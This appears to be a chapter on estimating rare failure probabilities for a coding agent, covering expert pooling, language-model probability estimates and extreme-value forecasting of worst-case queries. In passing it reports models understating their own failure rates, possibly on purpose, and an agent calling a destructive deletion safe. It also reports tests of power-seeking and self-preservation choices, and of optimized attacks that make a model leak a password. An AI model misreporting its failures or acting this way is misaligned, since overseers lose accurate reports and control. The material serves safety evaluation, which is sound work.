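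In 2023, Karmarkar and Kupor found the opposite in 13 experiments in which the list also gave the probability of each route. In one experiment, people read that everyone had a 58% chance of getting an infection from a flea bite. Those who also read the chances for seven kinds of flea, each around 8%, judged infection less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor attributed this to small numbers making people think that the event is unlikely.

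Ingendahl and colleagues ran six experiments to find out why a small minority with very low answers had produced much of the effect. Some of these people had averaged the seven probabilities when they should have added them. When people explained their answers, the effect was strong among those who did not mention the 58% and absent among those who did. Practice on a similar sum removed the effect in the flea example, but a large effect remained in another example with 21 routes and no stated total, even when people saw a pie chart. Misreading therefore explains much of the effect but probably not all of it.

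The developer can avoid both problems by having the engineers judge the individual steps and routes and using a computer to multiply and add their estimates. The engineers can then see the total and object to it, preferably by naming the step they think is wrong. All these experiments concerned fairly common events and lists of alternative routes, so they don't show that multiplying four judged steps estimates the probability of a one-in-a-million event more accurately than asking for that probability directly. The better reason for splitting the failure into steps is that tests can replace some of the judgements.

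### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

If one engineer is well calibrated and another is not, giving their answers equal weight seems wasteful. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the Classical Model that weights experts by performance. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer about ten calibration questions from their own field. They don't know the true answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question, the experts give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile.

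If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the highest, and 5% above that. With N questions, observed shares s_i and expected shares p_i, the analyst calculates

2N Σ s_i ln(s_i/p_i)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The result is a p-value, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The table gives the score for ten questions when the misses fall equally above and below the expert's ranges and the other true values fall equally on either side of the median.

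| True values outside the expert's 90% range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.55 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

An expert's weight is their accuracy score multiplied by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. Informativeness varies much less than accuracy, so an expert cannot make up for wrong answers by giving narrow ranges.

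Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of those studies, according to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. However, that comparison favors performance weighting because it used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results.

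In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) run a fairer test on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's questions and scored the pooled answers on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since the average accuracy score was slightly lower with performance weights than with equal weights (0.43 against 0.54, where a perfect assessor would average 0.5). The gain was larger in studies that had one very good expert.

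Differences in the experts' performance could also have been due to luck. To check this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance would explain, so some experts are better at these judgements than others.

This is a good record, although the method's inventor helped compile it and it covers only questions whose answers were soon known. The coding agent's developer should choose calibration questions as similar as possible to the target question, such as "In how many of last quarter's five million tasks did the agent edit a file outside the requested folder?" If there are too few suitable questions, it is reasonable to weight the experts equally.

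Even with equal weights, the result depends on whether the developer averages the experts' quantiles, such as their medians, or their probability distributions. Suppose one expert's 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions keeps both possibilities. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true number, 200. Across 570 such questions, averaging medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the equally weighted average distribution, and 1.65 times as large as taking the median of a performance-weighted one.

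### Choosing a pooling rule

Suppose three engineers still disagree after the discussion and put the agent's failure probability per task at 10^-3, 10^-5 and 10^-7. The last two columns of the table show how the pooled estimate would change if one of them had given a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Pooled probability | Deletions a year | Lowest answer 10^-13 | Highest answer 10^-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
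| Arithmetic mean | 3.4 × 10^-4 | 6,700 | 3.4 × 10^-4 | 3.3 × 10^-3 |
| Median | 10^-5 | 200 | 10^-5 | 10^-5 |
| Geometric mean | 10^-5 | 200 | 10^-7 | 2.2 × 10^-5 |

The arithmetic mean suits decisions that depend on the expected number of deletions, such as how much money to set aside for compensation or whether to release the agent. If each engineer is equally likely to be right, the expected number is 6,700. Almost all of that total comes from the most pessimistic engineer's estimate, so the developer should examine that engineer's reasons first.

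The median shows what a typical panel member believes, and one extreme answer barely changes it. It is a sensible choice for deciding which of several failures to investigate first. However, the median would also barely change if the extreme answer came from an engineer who alone had found a real fault.

The geometric mean averages the exponents of a panel's estimates when they are written as powers of ten. It is useful for tracking the panel's central opinion across versions of the agent, because a change in any member's estimate affects it. It is a risky basis for a release decision, because one absurdly low estimate can reduce it a hundredfold and a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

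In this example, the engineer's estimate of 10^-3 needs explaining. At that rate, 30,000 representative tasks would have produced about 30 deletions, and the chance of seeing none is about one in ten trillion. The engineer may have forgotten the test, or may believe that it left out the tasks in which the agent has full access. If the engineer had forgotten the test and now says 10^-4, the arithmetic mean falls to 3.7 × 10^-5, or about 730 deletions a year. If the test did leave out those tasks, the engineer's original estimate is the most valuable one on the panel.

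The NRC had to make the same choice with real disagreements. Its panelists broadly agreed about what causes pipes to break, but their numerical estimates differed widely, especially for the largest breaks. The 95% confidence intervals around some of the group's estimates spanned as much as a factor of 1,000.

For one class of large break in boiling-water reactors, the arithmetic mean of the panelists' estimates was 2.6 × 10^-4 a year, or about one break per 3,800 years of a reactor's operation. The geometric mean was 41 times lower, about one per 160,000 years. Most of the gap came from one panelist, who expected cracks in certain large pipes to lead straight to a major break and estimated a frequency about a hundred times higher than the others. For the very largest breaks in the same type of reactor, two panelists gave estimates about a hundred times lower than the rest, and the geometric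 mean fell to a fifth of the median.

The NRC also tried averaging the panelists' whole distributions. The resulting medians were mostly within a factor of two of those from the geometric mean, but for the largest breaks in pressurized-water reactors the 95th percentile was 42 times higher. The choice of method can therefore greatly change the estimate of how high the rate could plausibly be.

The NRC could check the panel's estimates against the operating record only for the smallest breaks. The panel's mean estimate was less than 20% above the observed frequency for boiling-water reactors and about twice the observed frequency for pressurized-water reactors. Many panelists had started from that same record, so the agreement is weaker evidence that their estimates are accurate than it would be if they had not. It also doesn't show whether their estimates are accurate for breaks that have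 never happened.

The NRC presented the geometric means as its summary of the panel's opinion but did not recommend any one set of estimates for every use. When its staff chose a pipe size for a proposed safety rule, they considered the results of all the pooling methods.

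## Asking a language model for a small probability

The coding agent's developer can also question a language model, which answers in seconds and costs little to ask a thousand times. The developer could ask a capable model about an outside event, such as a customer losing data to any coding agent next year. It could ask the agent itself, or another model, how often the agent deletes production data. Or, without asking anything, it could use the probabilities the agent calculates as it writes to measure how likely a deletion command is in a particular situation. A model that does well on one of these may do badly on the others. For example, its training data may include how often lightning kills people but no record of the model's own mistakes.

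### What each number measures

A stated probability is a number the model writes in its answer, such as "0.001%". The model produces it token by token, like any other text.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token before it produces one. A developer can ask, "Will this task end in an unauthorized deletion, yes or no?" and read the probability the model gave to the token "yes", which is that answer's token probability. The developer can also ask the same question many times and count how often the model answers "yes". If the model answers without reasoning first and draws each token according to its probability, this frequency will approach the token probability.

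Neither number is the probability of a deletion. A model with good reason to estimate that probability at one in 1,000 should still answer "no" every time, so the token probability of "yes" could be zero even with 20,000 deletions a year. The probability that a model gives to a sentence describing an event is no better a guide. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that such probabilities do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones when the possible events are unusual.

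For the agent's own actions, token probabilities are more useful, because they determine what the agent does. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the probability of a whole piece of output as the product

P(output) = ∏ P(token | everything before it).

If a deletion command consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.002, 0.01 and 0.05, its probability is their product, one in a million. The developer can find this with one calculation, whereas estimating it by direct sampling would take millions of runs.

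That figure covers one exact command in one exact situation. The agent can delete a database in many ways, and the developer would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. The developer may also be unable to see the necessary probabilities. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek show users only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, and a very rare command may well begin with a token outside those 20. Sampling settings also change the probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and then rescales them all to add up to one, so a one-in-1,000 token beside a single dominant alternative becomes about a one-in-a-million token.

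Reasoning causes a larger problem. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they act, and *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this text may already have committed the model to a choice. The probability of a deletion in a given task is therefore an average over all the reasoning r that the agent might write:

P(deletion) = Σ P(r) × P(deletion | r).

Suppose that in one run out of 10,000 the agent mistakenly concludes that the database is a disposable copy, and then deletes it with probability 0.99. After any other reasoning, the probability of deletion is one in a billion. A tester who reads the token probabilities after one ordinary chain of reasoning will see one in a billion, but the probability across all runs is about one in 10,000.

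### Stated against token-based probabilities

Whether stated or token-based probabilities perform better has depended on the task. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 choose the better of two chatbot answers in 7,000 pairs. The probabilities GPT-5 stated for its choices had an average calibration error of 0.12, against 0.27 for token probabilities. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, also found a lower error for stated probabilities when Qwen3-32B sorted texts into categories, though the gap was smaller (0.235 against 0.283).

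*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite order for ranges around rough numerical estimates. The ranges GPT-4o-mini stated should have contained the true answer 99% of the time, but they contained it 64% of the time. Ranges built from its token probabilities contained it 90% of the time.

Token probabilities can be wrong even when the right answer is obvious. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated* (2024) tested models on coins, dice and similar cases, and found that the order and choice of words distorted the models' probabilities. GPT-4o-mini often picked whichever of two options came first in the prompt, regardless of how likely each was.

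All these errors are far larger than the probability of a rare failure. For example, an error of 0.12 is 120,000 times a probability of one in a million.

### Rounding to multiples of five

Language models use few of the possible values when they state their confidence as a number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions in general knowledge and mathematics and to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 most often gave a confidence of 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, but was right on only 79% of those.

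A scale from 0 to 20 gave slightly more informative answers than the usual scale, but models still tended to give round numbers, even on unusual ranges such as 0 to 73. Allowing decimals does not necessarily help either. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), two older models rated their translations on a scale from 0 to 1, and every rating was a multiple of 0.1.

A model that rounds to multiples of five has to choose between 0% and 5% for a rare failure, and 5% would mean a million deletions a year. Averaging repeated answers does not recover the lost precision. If the model answers 0% in 99 runs and 5% in one, the average is 0.05%, or 10,000 deletions a year, but that figure depends on how often the model happened to answer 5%.

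Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a finer method. For each digit of the stated percentage, it averages all the digits the model could have written in that place, weighted by their token probabilities. This raised the number of distinct scores from 12 or fewer to at least 630 on each of four datasets, and made the scores better at identifying which answers to trust. But the method is unreliable for probabilities far below 1%. If the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of writing 1 instead of 0 in the tens place, that alone adds 0.01 percentage points to the estimate, or 2,000 deletions a year. For an estimate of one in a million, that chance would have to be below one in 100,000.

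### Wording and verbal labels

The wording of the evidence also changes the answer. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short scene and a claim about it, and asked for the claim's probability before and after adding one sentence of evidence. Some prompts introduced that sentence with "Here is something else you learned", others with "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, the hearsay version moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less in the expected direction than the other version did. Discounting hearsay is reasonable, but a developer comparing two models must therefore give both the incident report in the same words.

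Jhang also found that asking for five estimates with weights made answers at the very ends of the scale less common in all 15 set-ups, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. The experiment had no correct probabilities to compare with, so it does not show that the new answers were more accurate. For a rare failure, they might be less accurate. For example, if a model puts 60% of the weight on 0%, 30% on 1% and 10% on 5%, the weighted average is 0.8%, which would mean 160,000 deletions a year.

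Asking a model for a verbal expression instead of a number doesn't avoid the problem, as earlier sections found for people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 probability expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions as people do, but gave most of them higher numbers than people did. The upward shift appeared about two points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", although that difference was of borderline significance.

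A second experiment by Petridis and colleagues is a useful template for other consistency checks. They gave each model a number, asked for a word that fits it, and later asked the model to turn that word back into a number. For most models, the second number was reasonably close to the first, but a few did no better than chance.

### Estimates of outside events

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports 241 models' estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. AI researchers had answered the same question in an earlier survey. The models answered with a number between 0 and 1, using as many decimal places as they needed. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the researchers'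 answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

The models' agreement is weak evidence, because they learned from much of the same text. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. A single run also doesn't give a stable estimate for one model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the estimates was 0.54 for one run and 0.85 for the average of five.

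The public gave much lower estimates of extinction risk when the response scale was one-in-X with reference events. Kauk used only one response scale, so it is unknown whether the models' 10% estimate would also be lower on that scale.

Models seem particularly weak at the extremes of a distribution, where catastrophes are. Epstein and colleagues used questions from a science competition whose answers are powers of ten, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. Across several models, the 99% ranges contained the true answer about 65% of the time. Coverage stayed roughly the same as the requested confidence level rose from 90% to 99.8%. At 65% coverage, a 99.8% range misses 175 times as often as it should. These were small models from 2024 and 2025, but Landesberg found a similar problem in GPT-5, whose 95% ranges contained the reference score 74% of the time.

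Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges by widening them according to the errors on 500 questions with known answers. This works well at 99%, but with n known answers, the smallest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n+1), or about 0.2% for 500. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million would take 999,999 known answers.

More capable models do not always give better estimates. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, studied forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, as in epidemics. The more capable models gave worse forecasts because they set the upper end of their ranges too high. The same models looked better under a common scoring method that covers only whether the quantity will pass one threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared human experts with language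 models playing experts. The humans' estimates allowed for more extreme outcomes as the AI systems being assessed became more capable, while the models' estimates showed no clear pattern.

### No tests below one in 1,000

No published test appears to compare models' stated probabilities below one in 1,000 with known frequencies. No one seems to have asked models for the same small probability as a percentage, as one-in-X and in log-odds, or to have tested whether a model can predict its own behavior when that behavior is this rare. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) comes closest to comparing these formats. Some of its prompts tell the model to reason in frequencies or to avoid favoring round numbers, but the model still has to answer in percent.

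Good calibration between 10% and 90% does not show that a model can estimate very small probabilities accurately. Suppose a model answers 1% for every event whose true probability is one in a million. Its calibration error on those events is 0.01, far below the errors of 0.12 and more in the experiments above, and always answering 0% would make the error even smaller. Yet the 1% answer is 10,000 times too high, and for the coding agent it would give an estimate of 200,000 deletions a year instead of 20.

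### A test with four scales

Anyone can check whether a model gives the same small probability on different scales. For the coding agent, the four questions could be:

- What percentage of tasks end in an unauthorized, irreversible deletion? Use as many decimal places as you need.
- One task in how many ends this way?
- Out of 20 million tasks, how many end this way?
- What are the base-10 log-odds that a task ends this way?

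Each question needs a fresh conversation, since the model might otherwise convert its previous answer to the new scale. The test should also include events whose probability anyone can compute, such as rolling a fair die and getting four sixes in a row (1 in 1,296), seven (1 in 279,936), nine (about 1 in 10 million) or eleven (about 1 in 363 million). It should also include four milder failures of the agent, with rates that the developer has measured but not published. Asking about all nine events on four scales, ten times each, takes 360 short answers.

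The developer then converts every answer to a probability per task and takes the median for each scale. An answer of zero has no logarithm, so it needs its own count, and a scale on which half the answers are zero has failed. The results for deletions might look like this:

| Scale | Median answer (hypothetical) | Probability per task | Deletions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.01% | 10^-4 | 2,000 |
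| One-in-X | 1 in 500,000 | 2 × 10^-6 | 40 |
| Count in 20 million | 50 | 2.5 × 10^-6 | 50 |
| Log-odds | −6 | 10^-6 | 20 |

Here the highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest. If the model gave the right answers for the dice on all four scales, it can handle the formats, and the disagreement means it has no stable estimate of the deletion rate. If its percentages were also far too high for the dice, the developer should discard the percentage scale.

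Agreement on all four scales would show only that the model's answers are consistent. The dice questions test its arithmetic, and a model that reasons before answering may get all of them right without having any information about the agent. Only the measured failures test whether it can estimate how often the agent fails. If its estimates for those are typically wrong by a factor of 30, there is no reason to expect its estimate for deletions to be more accurate.

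The developer can also check for consistency by asking for the probability of at least one deletion in a year of 20 million independent tasks. If the model gives one in a million per task but 5% for the year, the two estimates are inconsistent, because the per-task rate makes at least one deletion that year practically certain.

### A model's predictions of its own failures

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well nine models could predict their own behavior, running three of them both with and without reasoning. They measured how often each model did things such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected, or breaking a policy during a task. Then they asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 would be perfect.

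| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
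| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking the model about itself was never better than asking about AI agents in general, and measuring other models worked best. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found that models had no consistent advantage in predicting whether their own answers were correct.

The self-reports also made the models look better than they were. When a high rate of a behavior was harmful, models estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the rate for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure on any subject. An agent that answers "never" when asked about deletions may be underestimating its rate in the same way.

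None of these rates was tiny. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave out cases where a model behaved almost identically in every situation, because there was nothing to predict. That excluded any model that almost never fails, so the experiment cannot show how well a model would estimate a rate of one in a million.

Predictions of success on a particular task are not much better. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of their tasks. Calibration was best when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small untrained agent put its chance of success at exactly 0.50 before the first step of each of 64 simulated household tasks.

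A model's decisions may contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decision helped predict the true diagnosis even when the stated probability was already taken into account, though only slightly for the strongest models. The coding agent's developer could run the same comparison by asking for the chance that a command destroys production data and, separately, whether to run it. This would check whether the agent's decision is consistent with its estimate, but the estimate and the decision could still both be wrong.

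An outside check matters most when the same error causes both the failure and the estimate. An agent that mistakes a production database for a disposable copy will delete it and report that the deletion was safe. An agent might also misreport deliberately, and Blandfort and Pawar could not fully rule this out as a reason for the flattering answers. Training the agent on its own record is an unreliable remedy. When Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, the predictions improved narrowly, but the training also changed the behavior the models were predicting.

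The developer should therefore keep the upper bound of one in 10,000 from the 30,000 clean test tasks, even though the agent estimated one in a billion. The agent can help more by listing ways it might delete data, because the developer can test each one without trusting the agent's probability estimate.

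## Forecasting deployment failures from the riskiest test queries

All 30,000 of the coding agent's test tasks passed, but some probably had a higher risk of a deletion than others. If the developer reran every task many times, the agent might delete data in one run out of 1,000 on one task and in one out of a billion on another. Counting failures doesn't reveal this difference. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the failure probability of each test query, then use the highest estimates to forecast the failure probability of the riskiest query in a much larger set.

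### From the top ten test queries to a forecast

Let Q(n) be the per-query failure probability that only one query in n reaches:

P[p(x) ≥ Q(n)] = 1/n.

A test of 1,000 queries gives a fair estimate of Q(100), because about ten of its queries reach that level. It gives only a rough estimate of Q(1,000), and Q(100,000) has to be extrapolated.

Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p into a score,

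ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of 10^-4 has a score of −2.2, 2.6% has a score of −1.3, and 90% has a score of 2.3. The score rises with the probability but has no upper limit, so extending a straight line through the scores never gives a probability above 100%.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the maximum of many independent draws. If the rescaled maximum converges to a distribution as the sample grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Quantities with a hard upper limit usually lead to the Weibull family, and quantities whose tails shrink slowly, like a power law, lead to the Fréchet family. Many quantities in between, including normally distributed ones, lead to the Gumbel family.

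Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel case. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of queries scoring above ψ is

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ−μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ−μ)/β) when ψ is large.

Taking logarithms gives a straight line, ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The method fits a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

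Q_ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

(The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign before b.) Converted back into a probability, the forecast is a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C n^(−β), where C = e^(b/a).

Suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 test tasks makes the coding agent delete data with probability 10^-4, and that β is 0.2. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 9.21. With 100 times as many tasks, this value shrinks by a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5, to 3.667. The riskiest of 100,000 tasks should therefore make the agent delete data about 2.6% of the time.

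Jones and colleagues treat language models' scores as belonging to the Gumbel case, which the theorem does not establish. They support this choice with an analogy to training, where a model's error falls as a power law with the amount of optimization. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimization, so they expect a similar law. The analogy is loose, and the case for the method rests mainly on how accurate its forecasts were.

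### The worst task, any failure and the average rate

The 2.6% is the failure probability of the riskiest of the 100,000 tasks. Jones and colleagues use "aggregate risk" for the chance of at least one deletion across all those tasks, 1 − ∏(1−p(x_i)). They calculate it by simulation, drawing most of the probabilities from the test results and the rarest ones from the fitted line. A third quantity, the average failure rate, determines the expected number of deletions. The table gives all three for the example at three values of β, assuming the line holds for every task.

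| β | Failure probability of the worst of 100,000 tasks | Chance of any deletion in 100,000 tasks | Average failure probability per task | Deletions in 20 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 8% | 0.8 in a million | 16 |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 17% | 1.8 in a million | 36 |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 43% | 5.7 in a million | 113 |

Readers who mistook 2.6% for the average rate would expect 520,000 deletions a year instead of 36. They would underestimate the chance of at least one deletion more than sixfold if they thought 2.6% was that chance.

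Jones and colleagues also forecast the behavior frequency, which is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a given threshold. With β at 0.2, about one task in a million, or 20 a year, has a deletion probability above 10%. This forecast is the most useful one for an engineer who wants to find and fix repeatable failures.

All these figures depend on a part of the tail that a test barely samples. With β at 0.2, the riskiest 0.1% of tasks account for about 95% of the expected deletions, and a test of 1,000 tasks contains about one such task.

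### Forecasts for dangerous instructions and misaligned choices

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each, a version of Claude that does not refuse requests wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. Jones and colleagues put these queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, and calculated the probability of one fixed harmful answer to each query. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to make forecasts, which they checked against 10,000 to 90,000 others.

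A second experiment tested whether 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make misaligned choices. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, preserving itself or copying itself elsewhere.

The baseline method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, so it extrapolated from typical queries instead of the riskiest. The paper gives the average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into factors.

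| Forecast | Behavior | Typical error, top-ten fit | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | One fixed harmful answer | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Chance of any failure | One fixed harmful answer | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Share of queries above a threshold | A key word in that answer | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Failure probability of the worst system prompt | A misaligned choice | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
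| Share of system prompts above 50% | A misaligned choice | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

The top-ten fit was more accurate in every row, so the riskiest queries contain information that typical ones lack. But a 47-fold error is large for a release decision. With an error that size, the true probability behind the example's 2.6% forecast could be anywhere from 0.06% to near certainty. With 1,000 test queries, the typical error for the worst query fell to between 16-fold and 29-fold. The tiny errors for the worst system prompt are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because many of those probabilities were already high in the test and had little room to rise.

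The fixed answer is also a crude measure of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 or 500 answers per query and counted those that contained a key word. Their forecasts for the worst query were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. This is the most realistic of the misuse experiments, but it covered only 10,000 queries and failures common enough to appear in a few hundred answers.

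The forecasts mostly overestimated the risk. For harmful answers, the forecast was below the true worst-query risk in 34% of cases, against 72% for the baseline. Even a forecast exactly equal to Q(n) would be below the risk of the worst of n queries 63% of the time, because on average one query in n exceeds Q(n). The method's rate of 34% is well below that, which shows a clear upward bias. Jones and colleagues found that this bias grew with the length of the extrapolation.

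The longest extrapolations went from 100 queries to nearly 100,000, a factor of almost 1,000. Some forecasts of the chance of any failure covered 500,000 queries, but Jones and colleagues reached that number by reusing the same 100,000. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has tested it at that scale. For the coding agent, going from 30,000 tasks to 20 million is a 667-fold extrapolation. That ratio is within the range they tested, but the forecast reaches tasks 200 times rarer than any in their experiments.

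### Forecasts for unseen rewordings

Angell and colleagues forecast the worst case without fitting a tail. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

They mainly improve the inputs to this formula. They estimate the probability that a judge would call an answer harmful, whatever its wording, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results. They tested the formula on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, using a random 30% of them to forecast the other 70%. The forecasts agreed well with the results.

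That test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues set. The new set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Each request had 25 rewordings, so a random split would put some wordings of practically every request in both sets. The result shows that the estimates hold for new wordings of familiar requests, but it does not show whether they hold for new requests. Angell and colleagues say their estimates also predict average harm on unseen queries, for which the natural forecast is the mean of the test estimates, but they present results only for the worst case.

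The formula also can't estimate risks above the highest one in the test. If none of about 2,300 test queries exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1 and the forecast for 5,400 new queries is zero. By the rule of three, as many as one query in 770 could still exceed τ, in which case at least one of the 5,400 almost certainly would. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how severe language models' errors are, has the same problem. Its table of expected errors per million queries gives zero for one model at the highest severity, but a single such error in the test would have made the figure 250. The study fits a slope to the tail of each model's errors, but describes it as a summary of shape and "not a calibrated extrapolator".

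Forecasting beyond the worst test query therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, and that assumption can fail.

### Forecasts that were too low for eleven models

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports the most thorough independent test so far. Schwarzer and Niekum took real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and calculated the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. They did not repeat the experiment on dangerous substances because that would have required releasing potentially dangerous material. The method of Jones and colleagues underestimated the highest risk for all eleven open models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about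 60 times too low, although the extrapolation was only eightfold.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into three parts, the first of which is noise from having only a few top scores. With ten scores and the usual way of assigning ranks, this noise makes forecasts too high on average, which is consistent with the upward bias in the original experiments.

The second part comes from curvature, because the Gumbel case includes distributions whose tails are not straight on the plot. For normally distributed scores, a line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels would put the one-in-100,000 level 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the true level is 4.3. Heavier tails bend the other way and make the forecast too low, which is the more dangerous error.

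The third part appears when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation with a model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not predict how the model would respond to the attacks.

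This third problem may also explain why the two papers disagree. Jones and colleagues drew all the queries about one substance from a single model following a single instruction, which probably made them much more alike than real users' prompts. The coding agent's tasks come from thousands of customers, so they are more like real users' prompts. But an offensive first word is a mild failure, and all the toxic prompts came from one collection, so the errors may differ in size for deletions.

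Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its tail fits the line. In the password game, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model reduced the error about threefold. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They also warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of danger, for example if the model learns to leak the password later in its answer.

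### Signs of a broken forecast

The developer can look for curvature before release. It can pick 1,000 of the 30,000 test tasks at random, forecast the worst of the other 29,000, and repeat this many times. If the forecasts are consistently too low, the tail bends upwards or contains a rare group of risky tasks. A quicker check is to fit the line separately to the top 10, 20 and 50 scores, since a straight tail should give similar slopes. Neither check can detect a kind of task that is missing from all 30,000.

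Errors in the per-query estimates can look like a dangerous tail. Suppose that each of 1,000 tasks has a 1% failure probability, and the developer runs each task 100 times. By chance, the highest estimate will probably be 5% or more, and extrapolating a line through the top ten will predict risks that do not exist. Running the top ten tasks again would reveal the error, because the new estimates would fall back towards 1%. For risks well below 1%, most tasks would show no failures in 100 runs, and the score is undefined for an estimate of zero. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by stopping early on tasks that are clearly not among the riskiest.

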